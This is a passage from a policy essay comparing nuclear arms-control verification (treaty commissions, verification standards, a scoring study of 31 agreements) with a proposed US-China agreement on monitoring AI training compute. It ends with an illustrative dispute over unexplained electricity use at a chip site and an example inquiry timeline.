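Each of these treaties had a private forum where the two sides could raise complaints. The ABM Treaty and SALT I shared the Standing Consultative Commission, the INF Treaty had the Special Verification Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission. None of these commissions could vote or issue a ruling, so resolving a complaint required both governments to accept an answer.

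Talks between the two sides worked well for many technical questions in the 1970s. When American analysts noticed what looked like extra Soviet missile silos, Soviet officials explained that they were underground command posts, and further observation confirmed this. When the Soviet side complained that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view, the United States eventually changed them. In 1976 Soviet officials themselves admitted that they were late in dismantling some old launchers, and the two sides agreed on a new schedule.

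In all these cases, both governments wanted to keep the treaty, and an explanation or a small change was enough to settle the complaint. Because the talks were private, neither government had to back down in public.

Mayhew and colleagues blame the INF Treaty's collapse partly on a failure to make full use of its commission. They advise governments to raise concerns early and in confidence, before public accusations fix each side's position. The commission was indeed neglected, meeting in 2016 for the first time in 13 years and only once more before the United States announced its withdrawal. But the United States had raised its concerns about the Russian missile privately for a year before going public, without success. Inspecting the missile's engine and fuel tank might have settled the question of its range. If the missile broke the treaty, though, Russia would then have had to destroy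 a weapon it had spent years developing, so it had little reason to allow an inspection.

Russia's objection in the New START dispute concerned the war in Ukraine and American support for Kyiv, which the treaty's commission had no power to discuss. The inspection problem itself looked like ordinary work for a commission, with arguments over visas, flights and health rules.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

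American governments have used two standards for judging whether they can verify a treaty. Under the "adequate" standard of the 1970s, they had to be able to detect cheating large enough to threaten the country, and to do so in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification instead. It wanted more intrusive inspections and was less willing to overlook small violations.

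The standards differed less in practice. When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit of it. The officials who had defended "adequate" verification ten years earlier could have accepted that definition. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that a good system should detect patterns of marginal violations.

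Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors under the example agreement would catch 60 percent of training runs at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and 99 percent of runs ten times as large. Supporters could cite these test results to argue that no important violation would escape detection, while opponents could cite the same results to argue that a cheater would get away with four runs in ten.

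The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues from the history of nuclear verification that even when instruments have measurable limits and false alarm rates, deciding how much of the remaining risk to accept is a political choice. In the debates over a test ban, neither side's position followed from seismology alone. Opponents assumed that a state could easily muffle an explosion in a cavity, while supporters stressed how hard that would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Daley applies Gallagher's argument to AI.

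Opponents can therefore block a treaty by raising the standard for verification each time inspectors meet it. Daley expects the same with AI, where somebody can always describe another way to hide or split a training run. To make this harder, he suggests that researchers test proposed methods of evasion under conditions agreed in advance, disclose who paid for the work, let others repeat it, and publish the range of uncertainty. An opponent could still reject the result, but would have to say which part of the test was wrong.

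Gallagher's argument doesn't mean that doubters are usually wrong. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet biological weapons program were both violations. But claims that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit rested partly on a misjudgment about rock.

Critics also raised sound doubts about New START after 2023. When a senior American official said she saw no evidence of Russian noncompliance, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank skeptical of arms control, called the claim misleading because the United States could no longer monitor compliance properly. The institute was right that a lack of evidence means less once inspectors have gone. But that isn't evidence that Russia cheated on a large scale, which satellites would probably have revealed.

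### Scoring 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tries to measure whether governments demand stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. It scores 31 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database from 0 to 100, based on six features: the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, protection for satellites and similar means of monitoring, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

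| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the strongest verification systems better than how dangerous the weapons are. Washington and Moscow could each demand tough checks because they had similar weapons and similar reasons to distrust each other.

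That is plausible, but the scores can't establish it. None of the six features measures symmetry. The top three treaties were all between the same two countries, and the fourth, the Iran deal, was lopsided because it opened only Iran's program to inspection.

The researchers also chose the weights themselves, giving depth of access a weight of 2 and features such as independent inspectors less. Suppose one treaty scores 0.9 for access and 0 for independence, while another scores 0.3 and 1. If access counts double, the first gets 60 points and the second 53. With equal weights, they get 45 and 65. The researchers' online tool helpfully lets users change the weights, but a government could pick weights that favored the kind of inspectorate it already wanted.

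A high score also doesn't mean that a treaty will last. START I and New START expired, and the INF Treaty and the Iran deal broke down, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has very little verification, is still in force. States may find it easy to stay in a treaty that requires little of them. New systems of independent inspection have also become rare. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a separate study of 128 agreements by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, counted 17 new systems in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

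### Twenty percent too much computing

Disputes under the example agreement would probably begin with evidence less clear than a radar in the wrong place. Suppose a Chinese site with 100,000 H100 chips declares work totaling 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, but its meters show 300 million kilowatt-hours. At roughly 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity implies 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 percent more than declared. The difference, 5 × 10²⁵, is half the size at which the host would have to declare a run.

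The host might well be innocent. The formula assumes that chips work at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and if they averaged 33 percent while drawing the same power, the gap would disappear. Baker and colleagues note that the actual figure can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. Developers also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The repeats use electricity, but a company may leave them out when it reports the size of a run.

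A secret run could produce the same gap. At this rate, it would reach the threshold in about 180 days, so the two governments would have time for a careful inquiry. At a site with a million chips, a run that produced a 20 percent gap would reach the threshold in 18 days. The agreement should therefore set deadlines according to how fast the unexplained computing accumulates.

For the smaller site, an inquiry could take 60 days. Its steps follow the order Baker and colleagues suggest for escalating a doubtful case, but the deadlines are only examples.

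| Days | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A joint technical office | Privately sends the host the meter readings, the formula and its margin of error |
| 1 to 10 | The host | Explains the gap and supplies records of chip use, cooling and repairs |
| 11 to 30 | Engineers from both sides | Rerun samples of the declared work on the same chips and measure the power |
| 31 to 50 | Inspectors | Check more of the site's records, interview staff and, if necessary, see more detailed data |
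| 51 to 60 | A consultative commission | Receives a report on how much computing remains unexplained, with a range of uncertainty |

The joint office should ask first, because a question from technicians sounds less accusatory than one from Washington. The office can show all its evidence, since both governments already have the meter readings. If the suspicion came from secret intelligence, the United States could use it to decide which readings the office should examine, without revealing the source.

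If the engineers find that the chips ran at 38 percent of their theoretical speed, the site's total falls to 2.85 × 10²⁶ operations, which leaves 3.5 × 10²⁵ unexplained. That isn't enough for a run at the threshold, but the same gap in each of four quarters would be. The commission should keep a running total of unexplained operations for each site and for the country.

Suspicion could lead to a finding of breach in two ways. First, missing a deadline or refusing an agreed check would itself be a breach, so the accuser wouldn't have to prove a secret run took place. Second, if unexplained computing over 12 months exceeded 10²⁶ operations by more than the margin of error, the host would have to account for it or be in breach. The second rule would be harsh on an honest company with poor records, so it should start only after both sides have tested the formula on their own sites.

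A two-country commission could still deadlock over the report. The agreement should therefore let either government respond to a breach without the other's consent, but only with measures from a list agreed in advance. Daley suggests extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Baker and colleagues add that in extreme cases the inspector could demand that the host turn off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. That would stop a run in progress, but it would cost millions of dollars a day, even if the alarm proved false.

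The host could also resolve a dispute more easily than Russia could have with its missile. Since the undeclared run itself was legal, the company could end most disputes by declaring it belatedly and opening it to checks. The other government might reasonably ask for closer monitoring of that site for a year. But neither side would have to destroy anything, and a government that wanted the agreement to survive could accept those terms.
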